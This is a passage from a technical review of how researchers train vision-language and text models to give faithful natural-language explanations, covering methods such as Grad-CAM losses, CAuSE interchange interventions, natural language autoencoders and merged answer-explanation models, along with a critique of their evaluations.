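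where sim measures similarity and $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss separates the partners. One loss brings the image, question and explanation closer to the correct answer than to other answers. Another brings the explanation and answer closer to their own image than to images that have a similar question but a different answer.

The third loss uses attributions. A version of Grad-CAM finds the two objects and two words that contribute most to the correct answer. The loss then pulls the representations of the explanation and answer towards those of these objects and words, and away from those of the rest of the input. If the net contributes most to the answer "tennis", the explanation's representation should move closer to the net's.

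Rewarding matching attributions does not require the explanation to depend on the network, because two vectors can be similar even if neither was computed from the other. The attributions are also for the correct answer, regardless of the model's answer, so when the model is wrong, the loss ties its explanation to evidence for an answer it did not give.

Lai and colleagues measure faithfulness by asking three people whether each explanation is consistent with the answer, which is closer to measuring plausibility. One of the errors they want to remove is the answer "yes" to "Is it summer?", explained by saying that people are skiing and snowboarding. The explanation is a terrible argument for the answer, but if the model really did answer "yes" because of the skiers, the explanation is faithful, and training the model not to give it would hide the fault.

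### Rewarding the better of two explanations

The Grad-CAM loss keeps the human-written explanation but changes which parts of the input it depends on. A language model can instead write several explanations and be trained to prefer those whose attributions match the answer's. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) did this with two Llama models on text-only multiple-choice questions.

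Admoni and colleagues had a model answer each question and then write five explanations. They computed attributions for the answer and for each explanation, and ranked the explanations by how closely their attributions matched the answer's in ordering the input words by importance. They then used the best and worst explanations as a training pair for direct preference optimisation, which makes a model more likely to write the preferred text and less likely to write the rejected one.

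They then tested the tuned model's explanations of both the original model's answers and its own. The table shows average agreement on ECQA, a set of commonsense questions, with LIME used to compute the attributions. Rank correlation compares how the words are ordered by importance. Both measures can range from −1 to 1.

| Answers from | Explanations from | Llama 3.1 8B, rank correlation | Llama 3.1 8B, cosine | Llama 3.2 3B, rank correlation |
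|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.182 | 0.081 | 0.225 |
| Original | Tuned | 0.202 | 0.081 | 0.227 |
| Tuned | Tuned | 0.206 | 0.097 | 0.247 |

With the larger model, most of the gain in rank correlation remained when the original model answered. The gain in cosine almost disappeared, and so did the smaller model's gain in rank correlation. Admoni and colleagues conclude that shared representations make answers and explanations more consistent. However, the last two rows differ only in which model answers, so much of the improvement must come from changes in the answers or their attributions. Freezing the answer predictor prevents these changes. Accuracy fell by only about a point or less, so checking it would not have revealed them.

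The improvements also did not carry over to other attribution methods. Models tuned with a form of integrated gradients showed no consistent gain when evaluated with LIME, and every change in average rank correlation was below 0.01 on the dataset they were tuned for. Admoni and colleagues take this as evidence that each method captures a different kind of importance. They reject the explanation that the models exploit quirks of a method, because training on rank correlation also improved cosine similarity. That argument is weak, since both measures are computed from the same attributions and exploiting a quirk of LIME could raise both.

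A more basic problem may be that the methods barely agree on which explanations are good. LIME and integrated gradients ranked the same explanation first about 20% of the time, and their top-three agreement was about 60%. Two random rankings of five explanations would produce the same figures, though Admoni and colleagues call this moderate agreement. Judged by integrated gradients, preferring the explanations that LIME ranks highest may therefore be no better than choosing at random. Wu and Mooney's result is more encouraging, because training with Grad-CAM raised a score based on LIME.

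When Admoni and colleagues fine-tuned the larger model only on the preferred explanations, its average rank correlation fell from 0.182 to 0.107. Wu and Mooney also trained a generator only on explanations their filter selected, so the filter's success may not extend to other models.

*Be Faithful When Response* (2026) describes a stricter filter for vision-language models. Another model grades each piece of written reasoning from 0 to 2 on four criteria, including its use of visual evidence, and only perfect scores pass. The reasoning must also score above zero on a causal test that intervenes on its parts. If several attempts at a question pass, the filter keeps the one with the strongest causal evidence. It can replace a bad explanation with a better one, whereas Wu and Mooney's filter could only drop the question.

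### Training on explanations built from attributions

None of these losses directly teaches a model to name what its answer depended on. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, taught this by building the explanations from attributions. They used two sizes of Tulu 2, a language model based on Llama 2, and three tasks: judging the sentiment of tweets, deciding whether one sentence entails another, and sorting news by topic.

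For each word $w$ in an input $x$, they replaced the word with a blank and measured how much the probability of the model's own prediction $\hat y$ fell:

$$I(w) = p(\hat y \mid x) - p(\hat y \mid x_{-w})$$

The explanation was the word that most weakened the prediction when blanked out. For example, if blanking "hate" in "I hate waking up early" most weakened the prediction "negative", the model learned to give "hate" as the most important word. Other versions learned to rewrite the text with that word blanked out, or to replace the word so that the prediction would change.

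Doi and colleagues trained each model on 50,000 such explanations, mixed with 10,000 examples of its earlier training data. To test an explanation, they edited the input accordingly and counted the explanation as faithful if the model's prediction changed. These are the results for models that learned to name a word:

| Model and task | Faithful, before | Faithful, after | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, after |
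|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, sentiment | 12.0% | 30.0% | 73.7% | 80.4% |
| 7B, entailment | 19.9% | 45.7% | 76.0% | 68.5% |
| 7B, news | 24.8% | 19.9% | 75.0% | 53.2% |
| 13B, sentiment | 14.0% | 25.5% | 71.2% | 78.8% |
| 13B, entailment | 17.7% | 29.9% | 81.4% | 65.3% |
| 13B, news | 18.5% | 28.1% | 81.5% | 59.7% |

Faithfulness improved in five of the six cases. Training on the correct labels instead of explanations gave little or no improvement in this style, so additional training on the tasks does not explain the gains. The percentages are low partly because the test is strict. Often no single word is enough to change a prediction, and even the constructed explanations for sentiment passed only 34.2% of the time with the smaller model and 30.4% with the larger one. The trained models came fairly close to those figures.

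Some of the improvement carried over to new settings. Training the larger model on sentiment raised faithfulness by 7.2 percentage points on entailment and 4.4 on news. On sentiment, when the models could name any number of words, faithfulness roughly doubled, to 45.1% for the smaller model and 43.5% for the larger. Models trained to name words also got better at blanking or replacing them. Training models to blank or replace words did not transfer reliably to new tasks.

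Doi and colleagues report no significant drop in accuracy, but accuracy on news fell by about 22 points in both models, far more than chance would explain with about 5,000 test examples. The training loss covered only the words of the explanations, but the same weights also produce the predictions. The trained models may therefore have become easier to explain, for instance because changing one word now flips their predictions more often. Researchers could separate this effect from any improvement in the explanations by having the trained model explain the original model's predictions and testing the edits on the original.

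It is also unclear whether the models learned about themselves or about which words usually matter. The larger model's faithful explanations often named words like "hate" and "love" for sentiment, and "Iraq" and "Google" for news. Doi and colleagues take this variety as a sign that the model does not follow one fixed rule. But a person who had never seen the model might well choose the same words. Training one model on explanations built from another model's attributions would help settle this. If faithfulness rose as much as it does when a model trains on explanations built from its own attributions, the training would mostly be teaching general knowledge about the task.

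For the tennis photograph, the same method would hide each object in turn, find the one whose removal most weakened the answer, and train the generator to name it. If that object were the net, the training sentence would mention the net, whatever the human annotator wrote. This fixes the wording problem that the Grad-CAM loss leaves. The method would work less well if the net or the rackets alone were enough for the answer, because hiding one object at a time would then make both look unimportant.

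## Training the explanation generator to respond to interventions as the answer predictor does

Two outputs can have identical attributions and still respond differently when a feature changes. Suppose a system answers "tennis" if its features show either a court or a racket, but writes "They are holding tennis rackets" only if they show both. For a picture with both, integrated gradients splits the credit equally between the two features for each output, so the cosine similarity of the attributions is 1 and a loss based on it is already at its minimum. But if someone replaces the racket feature with its value from a picture without a racket, the system still answers "tennis" but no longer writes the sentence.

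Intervention training makes replacements like this and penalises the explanation generator when it responds differently from the answer predictor. The replacements also create combinations of features that the training data lacks. In the court-and-racket model, replacing only the racket feature produces an internal representation of a court without a racket. A head that reads the racket then behaves differently from one that reads the court.

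Matching responses does not determine the explanation's wording, and neither does matching attributions. A head that responds only to the court can still produce the sentence about rackets.

### Interchange interventions and causal abstraction

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, train networks with a replacement called an interchange intervention. It takes two inputs, a base $b$ and a source $s$. The network $N$ processes the base again, but with some of its internal units $V$ fixed at the values they had for the source:

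$$\text{IntInv}(N, b, s, V) = N_{V \leftarrow V(s)}(b)$$

The aim is to make the network work in the way that a simpler causal model $H$, such as a short program, describes. Each variable $V_H$ in the simple model corresponds to a set of units $\Pi(V_H)$ in the network. The simple model is a causal abstraction of the network if the same intervention has the same effect on both, for every pair of inputs:

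$$\text{IntInv}(H, b, s, V_H) = \text{IntInv}(N, b, s, \Pi(V_H))$$

The percentage of interventions for which this holds is the interchange intervention accuracy.

Geiger and colleagues give an example of a network that always answers correctly but fails this test. It should output "true" only if its two binary inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are both 1. It has two hidden units, $h_1 = 0.45x_1 + 0.05x_2$ and $h_2 = 0.05x_1 + 0.5x_2$, and outputs "true" when their sum is greater than 1. In the simple model, $h_1$ stands for $x_1$ and $h_2$ for $x_2$. If $h_1$ for the base input (1, 1) is replaced with its value for the source input (1, 0), the simple model still predicts "true", since $x_1$ is 1 in both. But $h_1$ falls from 0.5 to 0.45, which brings the sum to exactly 1, so the network outputs "false". Six of the 32 possible interventions fail like this, so the accuracy is 81.25%. A single training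 step on one of the failures raises it to 100%.

The training loss measures the difference between the two sides of the equation. If it reaches zero for all pairs, the simple model is a causal abstraction of the network. With photographs, nobody can test all pairs, and *PLOT* (2026) points out that high accuracy supports the correspondence only on the pairs tested. The choice of units also matters, because a network may spread one variable over many neurons. For such cases, *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes a version that transforms the units reversibly, makes the swap in the new coordinates and transforms them back.

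### How CAuSE works

Applying this to explanations requires knowing how an explanation should change under an intervention. If a swap changes the answer from "tennis" to "badminton", no dataset contains the explanation that should accompany the new answer. *CAuSE* (Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) avoids the need for such data by attaching a second classifier to the explanation generator and comparing the two classifiers.

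CAuSE explains a trained classifier, which stays frozen. The classifier's encoder turns the picture and text into a single vector $h$, and a small network, $C_1$, turns $h$ into class probabilities. CAuSE converts $h$ to the length of a GPT-2 word vector and uses it as GPT-2's first embedding. Unlike in e-UG, GPT-2 does not receive the question and answer as text, so $h$ is its only source of information about the example.

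At each position in the explanation, GPT-2 computes a score, or logit, for every word in its vocabulary. CAuSE adds up each word's logits across all positions, and an aggregator network maps the totals to a vector of the same length as $h$. A copy of the original classifier, $C_2$, then predicts a class from that vector.

The training loss has four terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{explanation}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{imitation}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{interchange}} + \lVert W_{C_1} - W_{C_2}\rVert$$

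The explanation loss is the usual loss on human-written text. The imitation loss is the KL divergence between the class probabilities from $C_1$ and $C_2$. The interchange loss is the same divergence after an interchange intervention that swaps a random 20% of matching neurons in both classifiers at each step. The last term keeps the weights of the two classifiers similar. For training examples that the original classifier got wrong, CAuSE learns only to imitate the prediction, because the human explanation justifies a different answer.

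In the paper's worked example, $C_1$ gives the three e-SNLI-VE labels probabilities of 0.10, 0.82 and 0.08, and $C_2$ gives them 0.20, 0.65 and 0.15. The imitation loss is

$$0.10\ln\tfrac{0.10}{0.20} + 0.82\ln\tfrac{0.82}{0.65} + 0.08\ln\tfrac{0.08}{0.15} \approx 0.071$$

The paper reports 0.0307 because it uses base-10 logarithms. CAuSE then saves an activation from each classifier (0.67 in $C_1$ and 0.37 in $C_2$) and inserts it while the same classifier processes another input. The probabilities become 0.56, 0.24 and 0.20 for $C_1$, and 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31 for $C_2$. The resulting interchange loss is 0.083 (0.0361 in the paper).

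CAuSE makes all these swaps inside the two classifiers, not inside GPT-2. GPT-2 learns from the interchange loss only because $C_2$ takes its logits as input.

### Altering the vector and reading the explanation

Bandyopadhyay and colleagues alter $h$ to test whether the explanation changes with the classifier's prediction. For each test example, they find the most similar example that the classifier puts in a different class. They then search for a change to $h$ that makes the classifier predict that class, give the altered vector to GPT-2, and check which class the explanation names. The explanations usually include the class, as in "offensive because it promotes harmful stereotypes".

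The resulting score, CCMR, is the F1 score (a combination of precision and recall, here out of 100) between the classes the classifier predicts and those the explanations name. Some altered vectors produce text that names no class, so the composite score is the harmonic mean of CCMR and the percentage of explanations that name a class. For example, if CCMR is 26.8 and 80.2% of explanations name a class, the composite is $2 \times 26.8 \times 80.2 / (26.8 + 80.2) = 40.2$.

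In the paper's text, the class comes from the explanation, as described here, but in its printed algorithm the class comes from $C_2$. The scores probably come from the explanations, because one comparison system trained only on the explanation loss, which leaves $C_2$ untrained, still matched a classifier on unaltered inputs with an F1 of 99.5.

This table gives composite scores for four classifiers, each score recomputed from its two components. Hateful Memes is a dataset for classifying memes as offensive or not, with explanations that GPT-4o wrote and people checked.

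| Classifier and dataset | Explanation loss only | With imitation loss | CAuSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP+MFB, Hateful Memes | 18.2 | 10.5 | 52.6 |
| CLIP+MFB, e-SNLI-VE | 29.0 | 41.3 | 76.2 |
| CLIP+MFB, VQA-X | 59.1 | 58.8 | 60.3 |
| VisualBERT, Hateful Memes | 38.9 | 40.7 | 51.5 |
| VisualBERT, e-SNLI-VE | 59.2 | 68.9 | 63.8 |
| VisualBERT, VQA-X | 11.4 | 9.9 | 40.2 |
| FLAVA, Hateful Memes | 4.4 | 45.2 | 25.1 |
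| FLAVA, e-SNLI-VE | 63.2 | 67.6 | 68.5 |
| FLAVA, VQA-X | 41.5 | 29.0 | 44.9 |
| Qwen-VL, Hateful Memes | 55.4 | 65.6 | 66.0 |
| Qwen-VL, e-SNLI-VE | 77.9 | 69.6 | 80.8 |
| Qwen-VL, VQA-X | 18.3 | 8.3 | 28.7 |

The table gives 29.0 where the paper prints 42.9, because 42.9 does not fit two other figures the paper reports for the same system, a CCMR of 79.9 and 17.7% of explanations naming a class. The correction does not change which system ranks first.

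CAuSE has the best composite score in 10 of the 12 settings. Five of those wins are by 10 points or more, but three are by less than 1.5 points, which is too small to be meaningful with about 1,000 test examples and one random seed. For CLIP+MFB on Hateful Memes and e-SNLI-VE, the composite rose because CAuSE named a class far more often than the system trained only on explanations, which rarely produced usable text. Among explanations that named a class, CAuSE's were right less often.

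With VisualBERT on VQA-X, that simpler system's explanations matched the classifier's answers with an F1 of 87.5 on unaltered inputs. When an intervention changed the vector so that the classifier gave a different answer, the system's CCMR was only 6.2, although 71% of its explanations still named some answer. GPT-2 had apparently learned to recover the answer from features of $h$ that the classifier did not use, or used differently. The altered vectors may be unlike any that a real picture produces, which could account for some of the failures. Still, this result is more direct evidence than attribution similarity that two parts of a model can use different features of one shared vector.

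Agreement on ordinary inputs is weak evidence that an explanation depends on the classifier's vector. LLaVA, a separate vision-language model with no access to that vector, reached an F1 of 88.1 on VQA-X without training for the task, because both models often answer correctly.

### The cost in plausibility

CAuSE's explanations resemble human ones less than those from a generator trained with the explanation loss alone. On VQA-X, BLEU-4, which measures overlap in four-word sequences, fell from 0.41 to 0.19 for VisualBERT and from 0.45 to 0.07 for FLAVA. The drops on e-SNLI-VE were much smaller, for instance from 0.27 to 0.23 for VisualBERT.

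Bandyopadhyay and colleagues see this as a trade-off, since a classifier may not reason as people do, in which case an accurate explanation of its reasoning would differ from a human one. That is possible, but the imitation loss alone lowered BLEU-4 to 0.18 for VisualBERT on VQA-X, and the composite score also fell slightly. Most of the lost plausibility therefore seems to come from the extra constraints on GPT-2's logits, whether or not they make the explanations follow the classifier. Some of CAuSE's explanations are also ungrammatical.

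Two annotators rated 150 explanations of Qwen-VL's predictions on a scale from 1 to 5. On VQA-X, CAuSE scored higher than the simpler system for justifying the prediction coherently (2.53 against 1.90) but lower for fluency (2.55 against 3.05). On e-SNLI-VE, it scored lower on both measures.

### Whether the guarantee covers the words

Bandyopadhyay and colleagues offer a proof that training makes the explainer a causal abstraction of the classifier. The central step is a lemma that GPT-2 and the networks around it, together called $F$, return the vector they receive, so $F(h) = h$. If so, $C_2$ receives the same vector as $C_1$ and responds in the same way.

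The proof of the lemma assumes a vector with only two features and two classifiers whose weights are equal and fixed, whereas CAuSE's training only encourages the weights to be similar. The rest of the proof assumes that the encoder never gives two inputs the same vector. Even in the two-feature case, the proof has a gap because it uses only swaps in which the base and the source are the same, and these do not determine $F$. Suppose a classifier's score for one class is $h_1 + h_2$ and its score for the other is always 0. If $F$ turns (1, 1) into (0.5, 1.5), the scores do not change, so the equations in the proof hold although $F(h) \neq h$. Swaps between different inputs could rule out such an $F$.

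A sound proof would still leave a larger problem. $C_2$ reads summed logits, while a person reads words, and logits contain much more than the words reveal. Suppose GPT-2 must choose between "rackets" and "net" to end its sentence:

| | Logit for "rackets" | Logit for "net" | Probability of "rackets" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court in the picture | 5 | 3 | 0.88 |
| No court | 3 | 1 | 0.88 |

Adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so GPT-2 is equally likely to write "rackets" in both cases. But $C_2$ can detect from the logits whether there is a court, and can respond to every intervention exactly as the original classifier does. The lemma would even require this kind of hidden channel, because a short sentence can hardly preserve every number in $h$. After training, the aggregator and $C_2$ are no longer used, and the reader gets only the sentence.

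The composite scores suggest that training affects the text, at least the part that names the class. They don't test the reason after "because", so "yes because there are dark clouds" and "yes because it is black and white" would get the same credit.

One small experiment did test the reasons given in the explanations. A vision-language model received LIME attributions for VisualBERT's predictions and ranked the three systems' explanations by how well they matched the attributions. On all three datasets, CAuSE scored slightly higher than the system trained only on explanations. Its averages ranged from 1.01 to 1.15, compared with 0.87 to 0.98, on a scale from 0 to 2 where a three-way tie gives each system 1.

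### "Yes because it is black and white"

Qwen-VL answered "yes" to "Is a storm going on?" about a black-and-white photograph. The system trained only on explanations wrote that the answer was in the sky above the clouds, which sounds more like something a person would write than CAuSE's explanation does. But Bandyopadhyay and colleagues suggest that CAuSE may have exposed a shortcut in which the classifier relied on the lack of colour instead of recognising a storm.

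If the answer did depend on the photograph being black and white, the odd explanation is valuable because it reveals a shortcut. But the CAuSE paper did not test this by colouring the photograph, or by removing the colour from pictures of fine weather and asking the same question. GPT-2 could also have picked up the phrase from human explanations in VQA-X, where "it is black and white" would be a natural reason for calling a photograph old. CAuSE was also not very reliable in this setting, with an F1 of 61 on unaltered inputs and a CCMR of 18. The explanation is a good reason to run these tests, but it is not yet evidence of a shortcut.

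The annotators gave it a high rating for justifying the prediction, but they could not know whether the classifier used colour.

### When the words are the only channel

Natural language autoencoders, which so far apply only to text models, close the gap between logits and words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation $h$ from a target model in a short text $z$, and a second to reconstruct $h$ from that text alone. Both are trained to reduce $\lVert h - \hat h(z)\rVert^2$, where $\hat h(z)$ is the reconstruction.

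The two models could still develop a private code, but there is little sign of one. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested the descriptions by intervention. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet, and the description of its activation at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. They rewrote the description to be about a mouse, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then ended the couplet with a rhyme that suited the mouse about half the time. In another test, the model chose even numbers because its instructions said they would earn a reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made it choose odd numbers more often.

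Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that accurate reconstruction shows only that a text identifies an activation, not that it correctly describes what the activation does. They also read the steering tests more cautiously, because the added difference carries the content of the edit and the model may respond as it would to a prompt that mentioned a penalty. This would show that the altered state affects the choice, but not that the state was a belief about rewards. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) adds that training never requires a description to rule out other accounts of the same activation. The descriptions also contain many false claims about the model's input text.

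The objection seems right, and the court-and-racket model suggests a further reason for it. The features are (1, 1) for every picture with both a court and a racket. The answer head's weights determine whether the answer depends on the court or the racket, and the features don't include those weights. A perfect description of the shared features could therefore include both cues without identifying which one mattered.

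Two studies of text-only models fit this account. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked an AI agent to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Reading the model's activations did not improve the predictions, whether the agent used a natural language autoencoder, a sparse autoencoder (which breaks an activation into labelled features) or an activation oracle (a language model trained to answer questions about activations, as described in *Activation Oracles*, 2025). The natural language autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour. But for edits that did change the behaviour, the descriptions explicitly linked the two as cause and effect in only 0.6% of cases.

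Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether descriptions reveal that a misleading hint caused a wrong answer. Performance on this test stopped improving after the first 100 of 500 training steps, and none of their changes to the method helped much. With longer training, reconstruction improved but some other scores fell, including the score for identifying how the model solved a mathematics problem. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would do in other circumstances.

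### Learning from the results of interventions

An explainer can learn about the weights from training examples that record what interventions do. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, built such examples for text-only models. They ran a model on "Paris is the capital of", replaced one of its internal activations with the corresponding activation from "Rome is the capital of", and recorded whether the output changed and to what. They then trained a separate copy of the model to predict the result in words.

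| Explainer of Qwen3-8B | Replaced activations, fully correct | Removed hints, fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| Trained copy of Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Trained Llama-3.1-8B | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B without this training | 5.0% | 8.9% |

The second column comes from a similar test, in which explainers predicted how removing a hint from a multiple-choice question would change the answer. Here the explanation itself states the effect of an intervention and can be right or wrong about it, which CAuSE's training lacks. However, the statements are narrow and follow a template, and someone with access to the model could get the same information by running the intervention.

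Li and colleagues attribute the advantage of the model's own copy to privileged access to its internals. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) explains such results more simply, arguing that a copy already uses the same representations, while another model has to learn to translate them. This matters for systems like e-UG, whose answer predictor and explanation generator were pre-trained differently.

Broader training of this kind shows some promise. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict how edits to real prompts would change the models' own behaviour. The models' predictions improved, and the improvement carried over to new sources of prompts and to planted hints. But training models to write open-ended explanations of their behaviour gave mixed results.

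For images, the closest work concerns a model that generates pictures. In *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026) trained a language model to answer questions about the final picture from the generator's activations partway through generation. An explainer can answer from its own general knowledge instead of the activations, as *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) warns for text-only models. Yamamoto et al.'s explainer did much worse when it received no activations or those of another picture, so it was evidently using them.

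Yamamoto and colleagues then adjusted the generator until the explainer gave a chosen answer about the activations, and checked whether the finished picture had the chosen attribute. With the tightest limit on how much the picture could change overall, this worked 40.6% of the time, compared with 16.4% when a vision-language model judged the half-finished picture instead and 16.8% with an existing steering method. The explainer therefore uses features that help determine the picture. But it was trained to answer questions about what the picture will contain, not why, so its answers don't explain why the generator produces that content.

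## Using one model for both the answer and the explanation

A merged model uses the same weights to write an answer and then an explanation as one piece of text, instead of having a separate answer predictor and explanation generator. In *NLX-GPT*, Sammani, Mukherjee and Deligiannis (2022) built such a model and argued that merging makes the explanations faithful. Most current vision-language models are merged in this sense, so testing them helps check this argument.

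### NLX-GPT's claim to faithfulness

NLX-GPT combines CLIP's image encoder, which stays frozen, with a small version of GPT-2. GPT-2 receives the question as text, reads the image features through attention, and writes something like "tennis because they are holding tennis rackets". For an image $x$, question $q$, answer $a$ and explanation words $e_1, e_2, \dots$, the training loss amounts to

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p_\theta(a \mid x, q) \;-\; \sum_t \log p_\theta(e_t \mid e_1, \dots, e_{t-1}, x, q, a)$$

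where $\theta$ now stands for all the trained weights.

Sammani and colleagues describe the two parts of earlier systems as "completely independent". This overstates the separation in e-UG, whose parts train together and share UNITER's features. They write that training both tasks in one model "allows us to have faithful explanations", and present this as a simpler way to get what Wu and Mooney wanted from their faithfulness loss. But NLX-GPT's loss has the same two terms as e-UG's joint loss, and neither term depends on whether the answer and the explanation use the same features.

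They also propose two automatic tests. In one, a separate network is given the question and the explanation, without the answer, and predicts the answer. With the model's explanations, it was right 77.8% of the time on VQA-X and 73.4% on e-SNLI-VE, compared with 86.4% and 93.1% with human explanations. This measures how well an explanation supports an answer, so "They are holding tennis rackets" would pass whether or not the rackets had affected the answer. In the other test, the model is asked the same question about several similar images, and it scores worse if its explanations hardly vary. A model could pass by describing each image accurately, without giving its own reasons for the answer.

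Some of NLX-GPT's failures suggest that its answer and explanation can still be based on different things. Asked "Is it raining?", it answered "no because the ground is wet and the sky is grey". The explanation seems likely to have come from the picture and the answer from something else, though a model could in principle have said no for that reason. Sammani and colleagues suspect that the loss gives the answer too little weight because it weights answer words the same as all others, but giving them more weight did not help.

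### Better explanations, but not necessarily because of merging

In *Harnessing the Power of Multi-task Pre-training* (2022), Plüster, Ambsdorf and colleagues built a second merged model, OFA-X. They started from OFA, a vision-language model pre-trained on many tasks, and trained it to write the answer, the word "because" and the explanation. The table gives human ratings out of 100 for explanations of correct answers. The ratings come from separate studies with different raters, so small differences mean little.

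| Explanations from | VQA-X | e-SNLI-VE | VCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-UG (two parts) | 71.5 | 68.9 | 65.1 |
| NLX-GPT (merged) | 83.2 | 67.4 | – |
| OFA-X (merged) | 89.5 | 85.7 | 68.9 |
| People | 89.9 | 85.0 | 87.6 |

In direct comparisons on VQA-X, raters preferred OFA-X's explanation 43.9% of the time and the human one 31.1% of the time. The gains in plausibility are large, but the merged models also differ from e-UG in their image features and pre-training. Plüster and colleagues conclude that pre-training mattered more than architecture. When NLX-GPT used the same general kind of region features as e-UG, its METEOR score on VQA-X was 22.5, barely above e-UG's 22.1, although its CIDEr score was much higher.

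*Towards a Unified Model for Generating Answers and Explanations* (Whitehouse, Weyde and Madhyastha, 2023) provides a fairer test of merging. Its model, UMAE, also starts from OFA. It learns to answer, to explain a given answer, and to do both at once, with a marker in the input indicating which task to perform. The paper compares UMAE with two separately trained copies of OFA, one for answers and one for explanations. On 770 questions that all the models answered correctly, the separate models' explanations scored 42.4 on a combined measure of overlap with human text. UMAE's scored 45.8 when it was trained on the same dataset, and 46.8 when it was trained on other datasets too.

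Merging therefore seems to help a model write explanations that resemble human ones. Whitehouse and colleagues had hypothesised that it would also make answers and explanations more consistent with each other, but overlap scores do not measure that consistency. They add that comparing explanations written jointly with answers to those written for a given answer would require human judgement.

Learning to explain barely changed how accurately OFA-X answered. On VQA-X, a version trained only to answer scored 93.1%, and one also trained to explain scored 92.3%. On VCR, the answer-only version scored 70.3% and the other 71.2%. These differences are about as small as e-UG's, and they are not evidence that the two tasks depend heavily on each other.

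Plüster and colleagues say that their ratings measure only plausibility, and that convincing explanations make it more urgent to measure faithfulness. Ambsdorf, who worked on both OFA-X and the e-UG experiments, also warned that using one model for both the answer and the explanation may not be enough to make the explanation faithful.

### Uni-NLX's footnote

The NLX-GPT group's next model, *Uni-NLX*, both answers and explains in seven tasks (Sammani and Deligiannis, 2023). Sammani and Deligiannis acknowledge in a footnote that "explanations" here are "supplementary information concerning the predicted outcome", which the model learns to add through training, and do not describe a model's underlying decision-making process.

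This description seems right, but the paper later contradicts it by saying that Uni-NLX names detailed concepts "which influenced the prediction", such as a bird's red breast and greyish-brown back. The training data for that task make this hard to believe. Sammani and Deligiannis gave ChatGPT only the name of each ImageNet category, collected 50 descriptions per category, and assigned each description to three training images. The explanations therefore describe what a kind of bird usually looks like. A model trained on them could recognise the bird by its beak, then write about a red breast because that feature is common in the training explanations for that answer.

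### Shared weights without shared features

A merged model uses the same weights for every word, but it runs the computation again for each one, and the result depends on what it has read and written so far. When the model generates the word at position $t$, an attention head gives image region $i$ the score

$$s_{t,i} = (W_Q h_t)\cdot(W_K x_i)$$

where $x_i$ is the region's feature vector and $h_t$ is the model's internal state at that position. The matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the same for all words, but $h_t$ is not.

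Suppose the court's vector is (1, 0), the racket's is (0, 1), and both matrices leave vectors unchanged. If $h_t$ is (3, 0) when the model is about to write "tennis", the scores are 3 and 0, and softmax gives the court 95% of the attention. If $h_t$ is (0, 3) after "They are holding tennis", the racket gets 95%. So the same head, with the same weights, draws mostly on the court for the answer and mostly on the racket for the explanation.

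The same separation can happen in the rest of the network. NLX-GPT marks every token as part of the question, the answer or the explanation, so the model can tell which part it is writing. Let $s$ be 0 for the answer and 1 for the explanation, and let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be 1 if the picture has a court and a racket respectively, and 0 otherwise. A tiny network with two hidden units could compute

$$f(x, s) = \max(0,\; x_1 - s) + \max(0,\; x_2 - (1 - s))$$

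The answer depends only on $x_1$, and the explanation depends only on $x_2$. The two outputs have no features in common, even though the same weights produce both. Real models have many attention heads and layers, so some could matter mainly for answers and others mainly for explanations.

The answer also becomes a text input for the explanation, which brings back the shortcut from e-UG. Once the model has written "tennis", it can predict "rackets" from that word.

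Sammani and colleagues point out that NLX-GPT can also explain another model's answer if someone inserts that answer after the question. They present this as an advantage, but it weakens the claim that NLX-GPT's explanations are faithful. If both models answered "tennis" to the same question about an image, NLX-GPT would receive the same input whichever model's answer it was explaining, and so would write the same explanation. If one model relied on the net and the other on the court, that explanation could not be right about both.

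Merging the answer and explanation models even removes a restriction that e-UG had. In e-UG, the picture reaches GPT-2 only through UNITER, whose output has to make the answer easy to predict. In NLX-GPT, the explanation words can attend directly to the CLIP features, which stay frozen during training on answers, so the explanation can include visual details that were not used to compute the answer.

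A merged model's advantage is that it can attend, while writing the explanation, to the internal states in every layer from which it computed the answer, whereas e-UG's GPT-2 receives only UNITER's final vectors. A merged model therefore has better access to the information needed for a faithful explanation, but its training does not reward it for using that information.

### How much current models use the image

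Parcalabescu and Frank measured which inputs four merged models with seven billion parameters each relied on when answering and when explaining. They used Shapley values to find how much each word and image patch contributed, then summed the absolute values to get the share that came from text. They also computed CC-SHAP, the cosine between the input contributions for the answer and those for the explanation. The table gives averages for 100 examples from VQA, a large set of questions about photographs. In these runs, the models answered before explaining.

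| Model | Text share, answer | Text share, explanation | CC-SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA | 87% | 63% | 0.22 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 97% | 69% | −0.07 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 89% | 84% | 0.12 |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 85% | 83% | 0.43 |

In LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral, the extreme case, the image accounted for only 3% of the contributions to answers but 31% of those to explanations. Parcalabescu and Frank ask why a model that barely used the image to answer would use it to explain a decision it had already made. A likely reason is that people's explanations usually describe what is in a picture, and models learn to do the same.

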